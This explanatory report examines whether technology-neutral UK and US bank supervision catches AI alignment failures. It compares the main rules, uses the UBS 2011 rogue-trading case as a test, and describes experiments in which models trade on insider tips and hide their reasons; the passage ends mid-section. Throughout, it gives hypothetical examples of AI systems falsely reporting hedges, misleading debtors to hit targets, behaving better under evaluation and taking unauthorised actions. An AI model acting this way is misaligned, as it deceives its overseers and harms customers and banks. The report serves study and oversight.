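# Which AI alignment failures escape technology-neutral financial supervision

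## What is technology-neutral supervision, and which AI failures is it being tested against?

Technology-neutral financial supervision is the oversight of banks, insurers and other financial firms through rules that set duties or outcomes regardless of the technology a firm uses. Such a rule might require a lender to treat borrowers fairly or control its risks adequately, and it applies the same whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network makes the decision. Most of the rules that now govern artificial intelligence in British and American banks are technology-neutral. Supervisors wrote many of them with human staff and conventional statistical models in mind.

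AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what the people who build and run them intend. This research describes failures that banks' older technology did not produce, such as a system misleading its operators, meeting a target by means nobody wanted, or behaving better during a test than after it. Whether rules that never mention AI catch these failures depends first on what supervisors look for and how they get their information.

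### What supervisors do, and how they learn about a firm

Prudential supervisors check whether a firm is safe and sound, which covers its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), its controls and its risk management. In Britain this is the job of the Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), part of the Bank of England, which describes safety and soundness as being resilient against failure and avoiding harm when financial services break down. It aims to make bank failures orderly, with customers still able to reach the services they depend on, rather than to prevent every failure.

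Conduct supervisors, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), enforce the rules on how firms treat customers and behave in markets. In the United States, the division between conduct and prudential supervisors depends partly on bank size. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is generally the main consumer-compliance supervisor for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while smaller banks answer to their prudential supervisor for both consumer compliance and prudential matters. The same event can concern both kinds of supervisor. If a bank's chatbot quotes thousands of borrowers the wrong repayment terms, a conduct supervisor will want to know what happened to the borrowers, while a prudential supervisor will want to know whether the refunds could hurt the bank and what other problems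 its controls are missing.

Losses of that sort come under operational risk. Most national rules take their definition from *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standards for bank capital. It defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Because the definition covers both people and systems, a loss caused by software counts just as one caused by a clerk's mistake does.

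Banks must hold capital against operational risk, and the amount depends on their size and activity and, for larger banks, can also depend on their past losses. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, a bank uses its accounts to calculate a business indicator, a proxy for its size and activity, and multiplies successive slices of it by 12, 15 and 18 per cent. An indicator of €35 billion gives €5.37 billion. Banks with an indicator above €1 billion then adjust this amount by a multiplier, which compares it with fifteen times their average annual operational losses over ten years. The multiplier is one when the two figures match, higher when losses are heavier and lower when they are lighter, although national supervisors may fix it at one for every bank. Banks need not record losses below €20,000. An AI system that misreported its work for a year without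 causing the bank any loss would not change the calculation.

Supervisors rely on several sources of information. The most regular is the return, a set of figures that a firm files with its supervisor. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires data from every firm and checks the data's quality from time to time, either through its own inspections or through outsiders. It can also order a "skilled person" report, usually from a professional services company, on anything from the accuracy of a firm's figures to a risk it wants measured.

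Examinations go deeper: the authority's staff may concentrate on one trading desk, or one method of valuing assets, and interview employees, read internal documents and run tests. The authority aims to judge whether a firm's controls would prevent an operational failure, including serious fraud, that could threaten the firm. It states that it is not a fraud regulator and does not design its inspections to uncover every instance of malpractice. If it trusts a firm's own risk, compliance and internal audit teams, it may rely on their work.

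Two senior supervision officials at the Federal Reserve narrowed examiners' focus in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026). They told examiners to put material financial risks first and not to spend excessive attention on processes, procedures and documentation that pose no such risk. An examiner may issue a formal criticism on safety-and-soundness grounds, such as a "matter requiring attention", only if a deficiency has significantly harmed the bank's financial condition or would create a significant probability of such harm if not corrected in time. Examiners address lesser deficiencies with nonbinding observations.

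An attestation is a firm's formal statement that it has done, or will do, something the supervisor requires. The FCA typically uses attestations in four situations, and only the last requires the firm to send evidence. A senior individual may commit to report any change in an emerging risk, to complete some work by a set date, to complete it and confirm that it is done, or to complete it and show that the firm has dealt with the risk.

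Firms file incident reports after something has gone wrong, and new British rules on these reports take effect on 18 March 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines an operational incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations and so interrupts a service to outside users or affects their data. The firm must report the incident if it could pose a risk to the firm's own soundness, to insurance policyholders or, in the case of the most important institutions, to British financial stability. Firms do not have to report a near miss, in which no outside user lost a service or data. The matching rules in the FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026) apply to every firm with permission to carry on regulated business, as well as to payment providers and exchanges. Banks and certain other firms must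 also send the FCA a yearly register of their material suppliers.

Validation files are the only stream that deals with models themselves. Validation is an independent check that a model works as intended for its approved use, and the file records what the checkers tried, what they found and what limits they set. Supervisors expect banks to validate the models they rely on as part of model risk management, which also includes inventory, monitoring and governance. For an AI system, the validation file is probably the closest thing to a safety evaluation that a bank supervisor sees.

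All of this except examinations and skilled-person reports comes from the firm itself. A supervisor who relies on it can understand an AI system only about as well as the firm does, and firms do not always understand their systems well. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which around half of the respondents reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they use. Many firms buy their models from outside vendors.

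### Neutral rules and five ways an AI system can go wrong

A technology-neutral rule sets a duty or a result and leaves the firm to work out what that requires of its tools. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), called the Bank's 2023 model risk principles "technology-agnostic and outcomes-focussed". She added that the Bank had deliberately included factors relevant to AI models. Breeden tied the preference for flexible rules to the pace at which AI is evolving. A duty to understand and control one's models still applies when techniques change, whereas a rule that describes one technique becomes outdated with it. Breeden and Woods (2026), writing to ministers on the same day, reported that most participants in three roundtables with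 regulated firms saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance, though regulated firms have a stake in the answer.

Five concerns from alignment research make a hard test for rules of this kind. One is deceptive behaviour, in which an AI system causes its operator, user or overseer to believe something false in a way that serves its task or goal. For example, a trading assistant instructed to keep a desk within its risk limits might report a hedge that it never placed. The falsehood only has to help the task; the system doesn't need anything like a human motive. A chatbot that misquotes an interest rate because someone loaded the wrong table is not being deceptive, because the error doesn't serve its task or goal.

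Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective by means the designers did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when it arises in reinforcement learning. For example, a bank's AI collections agent might meet its recovery target by misleading debtors about what will happen if they do not pay. This would be both deception and specification gaming, because the bank would have forbidden that way of meeting the target.

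An emergent capability is an ability that nobody designed, predicted or tested for, and that people discover after training or deployment. A bank might approve a model to summarise complaints and later find that it can infer from payment records which customers are seriously ill. This matters even if no customer has been harmed, because the people who approved the model didn't know it could do this.

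A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability, or behaves better than usual, on an evaluation. A lending model might treat applicants fairly in the validation team's test cases and less fairly once it handles live applications. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is closely related. Both are a problem for banks because they rely on test results to approve models.

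Autonomous agency means carrying out multi-step actions with real effects without human approval of each step. For example, a treasury agent might move cash among a bank's accounts overnight, with staff reading the log in the morning. The Bank of England uses the term "agentic AI" for systems that pursue specified goals autonomously by using tools, learning from feedback and adapting to changing surroundings. In April 2025 the Bank judged that they were not yet widespread. A year later Breeden wrote that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Banks often buy these systems for their agency, so agency is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when an agent does something that nobody authorised and nobody could stop.

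Any of the five failures can begin inside one firm and spread. The Bank of England has warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit together. It considers this a danger even when each firm is well supervised.

### Four questions, in order

A failure can slip past supervisors for quite different reasons. Four questions tell the reasons apart.

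1. Does the rule reach this firm and this system? If it could describe the failure but leaves out the firm or system in which the failure occurs, the gap is a limit of scope.
2. Does any category in the rule describe the failure? If none does, the gap is a missing concept, and even a supervisor with full powers and staff would have nothing to apply.
3. Is there a test that would reveal the failure? If the rule covers it but no known test reveals it reliably, the gap is a missing method.
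4. Could the supervisor compel that test and use it? If the supervisor lacks the access, staff, skill or will, the gap is missing capacity.

The order matters because each gap needs a different remedy. More examiners will not help where no test exists, nor will a better test if the supervisor has authority only over the bank and the failure originates at the company that built the model. Britain has a regime for overseeing such suppliers directly as "critical third parties", but Breeden confirmed in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

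Some answers fall between yes and no, especially on the second question. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision publishes a table that banks use to classify their operational losses. The table has entries for "model errors" and for the misoperation of a model or system. The loss from almost any AI failure could fit one of these entries, but the entry may still describe the failure badly. Someone investigating a model error would look for bad data or a faulty formula, and might never check whether the system's report of its own actions was true.

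The fourth question covers both the power to demand a test and the decision to demand it, but a supervisor can have that power without using it. This difference was decisive in a well-documented case from before the present generation of AI.

### The test at work: UBS, 2011

Kweku Adoboli traded on the exchange-traded funds desk of the Swiss bank UBS in London. (An exchange-traded fund is a basket of investments that trades like a single share.) In September 2011 UBS discovered that he had built up large unauthorised positions, mainly in stock-index futures, and it lost $2.3 billion closing them. The fullest official account is the *Final Notice* (2012), the penalty decision of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which handled both prudential and conduct supervision in Britain until 2013.

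A trading desk can offset a large position with an opposite trade, so that a loss on one brings a gain on the other. Adoboli booked offsetting trades that he never made, so the risk looked small on the bank's screens. He booked some to a generic internal account, because the system did not require him to name the counterparty. Others were fund trades with a deferred settlement date and no external counterparty. He also entered genuine trades late, which let him manipulate the displayed profit and loss. Investigators later traced the concealment back to December 2008.

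The rules reached him, or rather they reached his employer. The FSA's Principles for Businesses bound UBS's London branch, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, supervised the parent. Both penalised the bank for weak controls, a finding that did not depend on how the criminal court labelled the trader's conduct. (The court convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position, acquitted him of four counts of false accounting and sentenced him to seven years.)

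Supervisors had also classified this kind of conduct years before the trader engaged in it. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) listed unauthorised activity under internal fraud, with examples including deliberately unreported transactions and deliberately mismarked positions. European banking law used the same definition of internal fraud in its own *Loss event type classification* (2011). That definition requires acts "intended" to defraud or to get round the rules, and the involvement of "at least one internal party". A trader easily meets both conditions. In March 2008, after a rogue-trading loss at the French bank Société Générale, the FSA also sent firms a newsletter about controls against this risk.

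UBS also had working tests, called reconciliations, which compare one record of a trade with another. A mismatch, or "break", means that at least one record is wrong. Adoboli's invented trades often lacked the second record that a real trade leaves, so they kept producing breaks. According to FINMA's *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion from June 2011 onwards. One month-end check found a break of 209 million Swiss francs, which an internal committee discussed on 24 August before concluding that no money was at risk.

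There were other signs. The desk's net revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and its managers did not ask how. Between 23 June and 15 July the desk broke its risk limits four times. On one of those occasions, Adoboli told his manager in New York that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million, at least twice the desk's limit. The manager congratulated him before reminding him about permission.

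UBS had a computer system that alerted managers to cancelled, amended and late trades, but its report on futures did not work until 26 August, and from then on it went only to the traders themselves. The larger problem was how staff responded to the warnings they had. Operations staff saw their job as helping traders to clear breaks. In the finance division, a junior controller accepted, without adequate challenge, Adoboli's requests to set aside $1.6 billion of profit-and-loss entries during August.

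The supervisors had ample powers and used them after the loss. FINMA capped the investment bank's risk-weighted assets, which limited how much risk it could carry, barred it from acquisitions and required approval for new ventures likely to make its operations more complex. The FSA set its fine at 15 per cent of the trading division's revenue over the previous twelve months, or £42.4 million, then reduced it by 30 per cent for early settlement, to £29.7 million.

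In July 2008, before the loss, UBS reviewed its own exposure to rogue trading. The reviewers found no deficiency that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period, but they found that reports on cancelled and amended trades were ineffective and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. They also suggested a specific review of controls in the exchange-traded funds (ETF) business. UBS gave the findings to the FSA, which was satisfied with the bank's plans to fix the weaknesses. In an internal follow-up in December 2010, reviewers concluded that communication and training had improved the culture of challenge, and that the suggested ETF review was unnecessary because internal auditors had recently covered the desk. Those auditors had found problems with supervisory reports in June 2010 but graded them as medium risk, which let them close the issue on written evidence without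 testing the fix. FINMA added that UBS assessed its operational risks largely through annual self-assessments by traders and internal controllers.

So the case passes the first three questions and fails the fourth. The FSA lacked capacity and will more than legal power. It accepted the bank's plans for its own repairs, and its notice doesn't describe the FSA itself testing the desk before September 2011. The evidence about the FSA's supervision is thin, however, because it wrote the notice to establish what UBS had done wrong and had no reason to include what its own supervisors had or had not checked.

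## What do current rules say about AI in banks?

The FSA fined UBS under principles so broad that they did not mention traders, futures or computers. In December 2026, banks that use AI are still subject mainly to broad duties of this kind, which supervisors have supplemented with more detailed texts. Six texts matter most, two American and four British. Only the FCA's Consumer Duty consists of enforceable rules. The others are guidance, examples, statements of supervisors' expectations, or working material for examiners.

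### The American guidance on models

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of state-chartered banks with state authorities. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017.

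At the same time, the agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, both listed as rescinded in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The word "complex" was not in the 2011 definition. The current definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. It therefore covers a program that estimates an applicant's chance of default from income, debts and payment history, but not one that simply rejects every applicant under eighteen.

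The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, which may follow from decisions based on their output. The 2011 guidance referred to adverse consequences in general and gave damage to a bank's reputation as an example. The narrower wording matters for alignment failures because it does not clearly cover a model that misinforms a bank's staff without costing anyone money.

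The more material a model is, the more work a bank does on it. Materiality combines exposure (how heavily the bank's decisions rely on the model's output) and purpose (how important those decisions are). A model that sets reserves for a large loan book would rank high on both. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for signs that it has become material.

Suppose a bank builds a model to score mortgage applicants. Its developers first write down what the model is for. They then test it on borrowers whose records they left out when building it (out-of-sample testing) and on borrowers from a different period (out-of-time testing). The model is usually validated before anyone uses it, but the bank may use it sooner, under tighter limits, if the business need is urgent.

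The validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. If they cannot easily check the theory behind it, they may use measures of its interpretability or compare its results with another model's. They also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the defaults the model predicted with those that occurred. After approval, the bank keeps checking the model as customers, products and the housing market change. If the predictions drift past a limit the bank has set, it may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

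The process relies on what the agencies call "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective about them and the standing to get them fixed. The junior controller at UBS who accepted Adoboli's requests probably had very little standing.

Banks often buy models from vendors, who may keep their code, data and methods secret. The agencies still consider validating vendor products an important part of model risk management. A bank that cannot inspect a vendor's model can compare the model's output with actual outcomes. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) opened a separate consultation in September on how banks manage suppliers generally.

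The guidance names none of the five alignment failures. The only "misalignment" it mentions is between the incentives of human staff, such as model developers and validators.

### How far the guidance binds

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC addressed its bulletin to every national bank, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies to every institution the FDIC supervises.

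Even the largest banks have no legal duty to follow the guidance. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Accordingly, they describe what "sound practice" involves and what banks "generally" do, and rarely write that a bank should do something.

A footnote still allows supervisors to act on a violation of law, or on an unsafe or unsound practice, that stems from insufficient management of model risk. The accounting firm KPMG also reads the two statements together to mean that departing from the guidance does not by itself draw criticism, but weak risk management does when it is linked to unsafe practices or legal violations.

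An examiner who finds that nobody validated an important lending model cannot simply cite the passage on validation. The examiner has to show that the omission made the bank's conduct unsafe or broke some other law. At banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, the principles that Guynn and Williams issued also allow a formal criticism on safety grounds only if there is significant financial harm or a significant probability of it. An untested model that has performed well so far might not meet that condition.

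### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

A second footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI (which produces new material such as text or computer code) from the guidance's scope, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving."

The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell rightly concludes that generative and agentic tools are still subject to supervision, because the general expectations about risk management apply to them. A bank using these tools must therefore still operate safely, but without the guidance's detailed account of what safe use of a model involves.

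The footnote ends by confirming that the guidance does apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It would therefore cover a conventional machine-learning classifier that a bank used to flag suspicious card payments, but not a large language model that replaced the classifier and did the same job. On this point the guidance is not technology-neutral, because its coverage depends on the kind of software rather than on how the bank uses it.

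The agencies have reason to be cautious. Outcomes analysis works well when a model makes a numerical forecast that a bank can later check against what happened, but a letter to a customer or a summary of a contract has no such outcome to check. The definition of a model also refers to "quantitative estimates", which hardly describes a chatbot's replies, so many generative systems would arguably fall outside the guidance even without the footnote.

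The exclusion also matters less than it first appears to, because the guidance cannot be enforced for any model. Banks and examiners do, however, lose a shared method. In terms of the four questions, this is a limit of scope, because the agencies have declined for now to extend the existing ideas of validation, monitoring and effective challenge to the systems in which deception and unauthorised action are most likely.

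In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments but changes no rules. DefenseStorm (2026), a security vendor, wrote that the agencies had not issued it by mid-June. The CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published on 9 July, still described it as planned. The agencies appear not to have issued it by early December.

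In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, went further in September, when their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

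A week later, a group of state attorneys general raised concerns with Congress about AI and the financial system. Pape (2026) writes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, which partly fills the gap. It introduced a framework to help OCC examiners assess how banks use AI in everyday business such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The title follows an executive order that gave federal agencies a new name for AI. "Super intelligence" covers everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, including ordinary predictive models.

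The new framework and the April guidance would therefore overlap, but the OCC distinguishes their scope in a footnote. The April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic AI. This distinction applies only to banks that the OCC supervises, because the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not join in issuing the framework.

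According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework for examining their use of super intelligence, and did not intend it to create enforceable standards. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework still gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reported that Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at the firm Polsinelli, suggested reviewing controls alongside vendor contracts and incident plans, which he considered especially important where agents can change account records or carry out transactions. The framework may therefore change what banks do, even though it does not bind them, because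 they want to be ready for examiners' questions.

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars:

- **Purpose** covers what the system may do.
- **Risk** covers the consequences if its output or action is unfit for that purpose.
- **Control** covers the means of preventing unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions, including human approval, model risk management, privacy and cybersecurity.
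- **Oversight** covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- **Resilience** covers how the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures while its critical business continues.
- **Assurance** covers the evidence that controls still work, drawn from testing, documentation, supplier management and internal audit.

An examiner can apply the first pillar to the treasury agent that moves cash among a bank's accounts overnight. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the bank may document what the agent is designed to do and not to do, who may start it, which data and systems it may access, and when it needs human review or suspension. This documentation could be useful later, since nobody can show that an agent exceeded its authority without a record of what it was allowed to do.

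Under the second pillar, the examiner considers what would happen if the agent made a transfer it should not have made. The OCC suggests that banks may classify uses by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much the bank lets the system decide or do on its own. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Other factors include whether anyone can reverse the action and how sensitive the data are.

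The OCC sorts systems by what could go wrong and how easily someone could stop it. This is better than the approach in the April guidance, which would exclude the simple payment agent both because it is rule-based software and because it is an agent. A bank could also apply the OCC's approach to a system built on a future technique.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, someone actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. If staff only read the treasury agent's log in the morning, neither kind of control is in place, even if the bank describes this as human oversight, because staff would learn what the agent had done too late to stop it.

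The OCC treats certain existing principles of model risk management as instructive but open to adaptation. Features of AI that may require adaptation include its rate of change, its non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and its reliance on models that a vendor continually updates. Each of these makes a single validation before launch less useful. For example, a bank may validate a vendor's model in March and be running a different version by May.

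Performance monitoring may therefore include real-time observation, and may address both average performance and rare events that could do material harm. Averages can mislead when an agent acts at scale. If it completes 9,999 transfers correctly and sends the next one to the wrong country, its success rate is still 99.99%. As with monitoring, the OCC lets the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing vary with how material the use is.

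For more autonomous or consequential uses, a bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and keep operating. The OCC extends this to outside agents that deal with the bank, such as a customer's AI assistant making a payment through the bank's app. It also suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the set of points through which an intruder could do damage.

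Almost all of these items use the word "may". For instance, the board may set an appetite for AI risk, but the OCC states that no bank has to define a separate one. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category. The OCC reasons that AI can introduce, amplify or modify risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, and that banks should handle AI's contribution within those categories.

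Managing AI under a bank's existing risk categories makes sense. A discriminatory lending decision is a compliance problem whether a person or a model made it, and compliance staff already know the law, which a separate AI department might not. But this approach also makes it harder to see a weakness that several systems share. If a bank's lending, fraud and customer-service tools all run on one vendor's model, three departments may each record a small risk without anyone recording the shared one.

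The April guidance addresses this problem directly for conventional models by making the assessment of aggregate risk from common data, assumptions or methods part of sound practice. The OCC does not require banks to aggregate AI risk in this way, although it lists concentrations among the subjects that internal reports may cover. Banks therefore have less encouragement to assess bank-wide risk from the more novel systems.

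The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It discloses that AI helped prepare the text and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

### Britain's model risk principles

The British counterpart to SR 26-2 is the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*. The authority published it in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It covers banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if they are incorporated in Britain and have permission to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital. These are mostly the larger institutions. The statement does not cover insurers or British branches of foreign banks, so it would not have applied to the London branch of UBS where Adoboli worked.

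A firm within scope applies the principles to all the models that inform its important decisions, and not only to its capital models. There are five principles:

1. The firm identifies its models, keeps an inventory of them and ranks them by risk.
2. The board and senior managers govern model risk across the firm.
3. The firm develops, implements and uses models to sound standards, including testing and documentation.
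4. Independent staff validate the models, monitor their performance and review them again periodically.
5. The firm uses mitigants, such as restrictions or adjustments to a model's output, when a model performs poorly or has known limits.

The most important difference from the American guidance is in the first principle, which defines a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority's definition also begins with a quantitative method, but the output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. A language model is a statistical method whose output is text, so it can fall within this definition. Generative and agentic systems are not excluded. The authority also expects firms to consider applying relevant parts of the principles to complex rule-based algorithms that are not models but materially affect business decisions.

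Suppose a banking group uses the same language model to draft credit assessments in New York and London. The American bank would decide for itself how to govern the tool, within its general duty to operate safely. The British bank would have strong reason to enter the tool in its model inventory, rank it and send it to independent validators. It might still argue that the tool only helps staff write and does not inform the credit decision, but that argument depends on how the bank uses the tool and would weaken as staff came to rely on the drafts.

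SS1/23 also contains the AI-related factors that Breeden mentioned. When a firm ranks a model that uses newer techniques, it may consider how far people can interpret and explain the model, whether the model uses unstructured data such as free text, and whether its data or designers may have introduced bias. These factors describe how hard a model is to understand. A firm could assess all of them carefully without checking whether the model behaves the same way outside its tests.

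A supervisory statement such as SS1/23 sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority expects, and falling short of it is not in itself a breach of a rule. However, one of the authority's binding Fundamental Rules requires a firm to have effective risk strategies and risk management systems, and the authority can treat serious departures from SS1/23 as evidence that a firm has broken that rule. It also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the firm's whole approach to model risk, under the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. Firms assess themselves against the principles in SS1/23 and draw up plans to remedy any shortfall.

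Like the American arrangement, the British one backs non-binding guidance with a binding general duty. But the American agencies have told banks that departing from their guidance will not lead to criticism, and the Prudential Regulation Authority has given no such assurance. A British supervisor can tell a bank that a missing validation fails to meet expectations without first showing that it threatens the bank's safety.

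### The Consumer Duty and the FCA's publications on AI

The Consumer Duty applies to many firms that SS1/23 does not cover, such as small online lenders with no capital model. These FCA rules took effect in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for products that firms no longer sell. They bind firms that provide regulated financial services to retail customers, as well as firms further up the distribution chain that can materially influence what those customers receive, such as the designer of a savings product that other firms sell.

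Its central rule is that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In everything it does for them, the firm must also act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover the design, price and value of products, whether customers understand what the firm tells them, and the support they receive.

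These rules apply whatever technology a bank uses. If a bank's chatbot tells borrowers that they can miss a payment without charge, and the bank then charges them, the rules on understanding and support apply just as they would to a letter or a call centre. They apply whether or not the chatbot counts as a model, and nobody has to establish why it gave the wrong answer just to show that customers received poor information.

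However, the Duty holds a firm only to what the FCA could reasonably expect of a prudent firm in the same position. A bank that tested its chatbot sensibly, noticed the error within a day and compensated everyone might have complied, while a bank that launched its chatbot untested and ignored complaints would have a much weaker case.

Firms must test communications with customers where appropriate, monitor customer outcomes and check whether some groups fare worse than others. The firm's board must consider a report on these outcomes at least once a year. This gives the FCA evidence that does not rely on a model's outputs about itself. Complaints, refunds and arrears may reveal a problem missing from a validation file, if the problem has reached customers and someone can trace it.

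That condition is the main limit on the Duty's coverage of alignment failures. An AI system that misleads the bank's own treasurer or conceals a trading loss may never affect a retail customer, so a prudential supervisor would have to catch it.

The FCA has so far preferred to explain how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and the programmes of its AI Lab. The Lab's programmes include AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support, and the Supercharged Sandbox, which provides computing power and data for earlier-stage experiments. The examples are not binding, but they show firms how the FCA is likely to judge conduct that the rules describe only in general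 terms.

Examples from live trials may be particularly useful because the FCA can observe a system in use before anyone complains. But firms volunteer for these trials, and those willing to have their AI systems watched are probably more careful than average.

In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop and deploy agentic products in financial services. The American agencies, by contrast, had left agents out of their model guidance because the technology was novel.

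The choice of audience is notable too, because the FCA's rules mainly bind the firms it authorises. A technology company that sells software to a bank does not normally need authorisation, but one whose agent itself arranges investments for the public may well need it. Because this depends on the activity, a developer could come to need authorisation if its agent begins by comparing products and later starts buying them. The FCA cannot extend its legal powers over other technology companies by publishing a web page, but it can use the page to tell them what their customers in the financial sector will be responsible for.

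### What each text asks of a bank

The table compares the four texts that set out a general framework or a body of duties. It leaves out the FCA's two publications on AI, since neither is a rulebook. "Report" includes reports within the bank, which are far more common in these texts than reports to a supervisor. Examiners' ordinary powers and the new British rules on operational incidents apply separately.

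| Text and legal force | Document | Test | Monitor | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SR 26-2** (US guidance; unenforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI) | Purpose, design, assumptions and limits; an inventory of models | Developer testing, then validation, usually before first use | Performance against real outcomes as conditions change | Monitoring reports within the bank; limits explained to those who use the model |
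| **OCC framework** (US material for examiners; no duty on banks) | Permitted actions, data access, ownership and grounds for suspension | Rigour and independence according to materiality; plans for containment and recovery | Average performance and rare harmful events, including in real time | Internal reports on material uses, incidents and concentrations; outside notices where law or contract requires them |
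| **SS1/23** (UK supervisory expectations; backed by binding general rules) | Inventory, risk ranking, design, limits and adjustments | Independent validation and periodic review | Performance against set limits | Model risk reports to the board and senior managers |
| **Consumer Duty** (UK binding rules) | Evidence that the firm is delivering good outcomes | Customer communications, where appropriate | Outcomes for customers, including differences between groups | A report to the board at least once a year |

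## If an AI system deceives the bank that runs it, does any rule cover that?

When a bank gives an AI agent work on a trading desk or in a back office, it learns about that work partly from the agent. If the agent's account is false, the validation file, the board report and the return filed with the supervisor can all be false too, even if every person involved was honest. Researchers have begun to test how readily AI systems give false accounts of this kind, and several of their experiments are set in simulated financial firms.

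### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment is in *Large language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023). The researchers put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in charge of a simulated firm's portfolio and gave it an inside tip about a merger. They found that GPT-4 would trade on the tip and then hide its reason from its manager. The model is long out of date, but researchers still use the scenario.

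Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the insider-trading scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agent sees a public recommendation to hold a company's shares and a private tip that a merger is imminent. It decides whether to trade, explains the decision to its manager, and then answers a direct question about whether it knew of the merger beforehand. No prompt tells the agent to use or conceal the tip. The researchers varied the agent's general instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the pressure it was under, such as the risk of getting caught.

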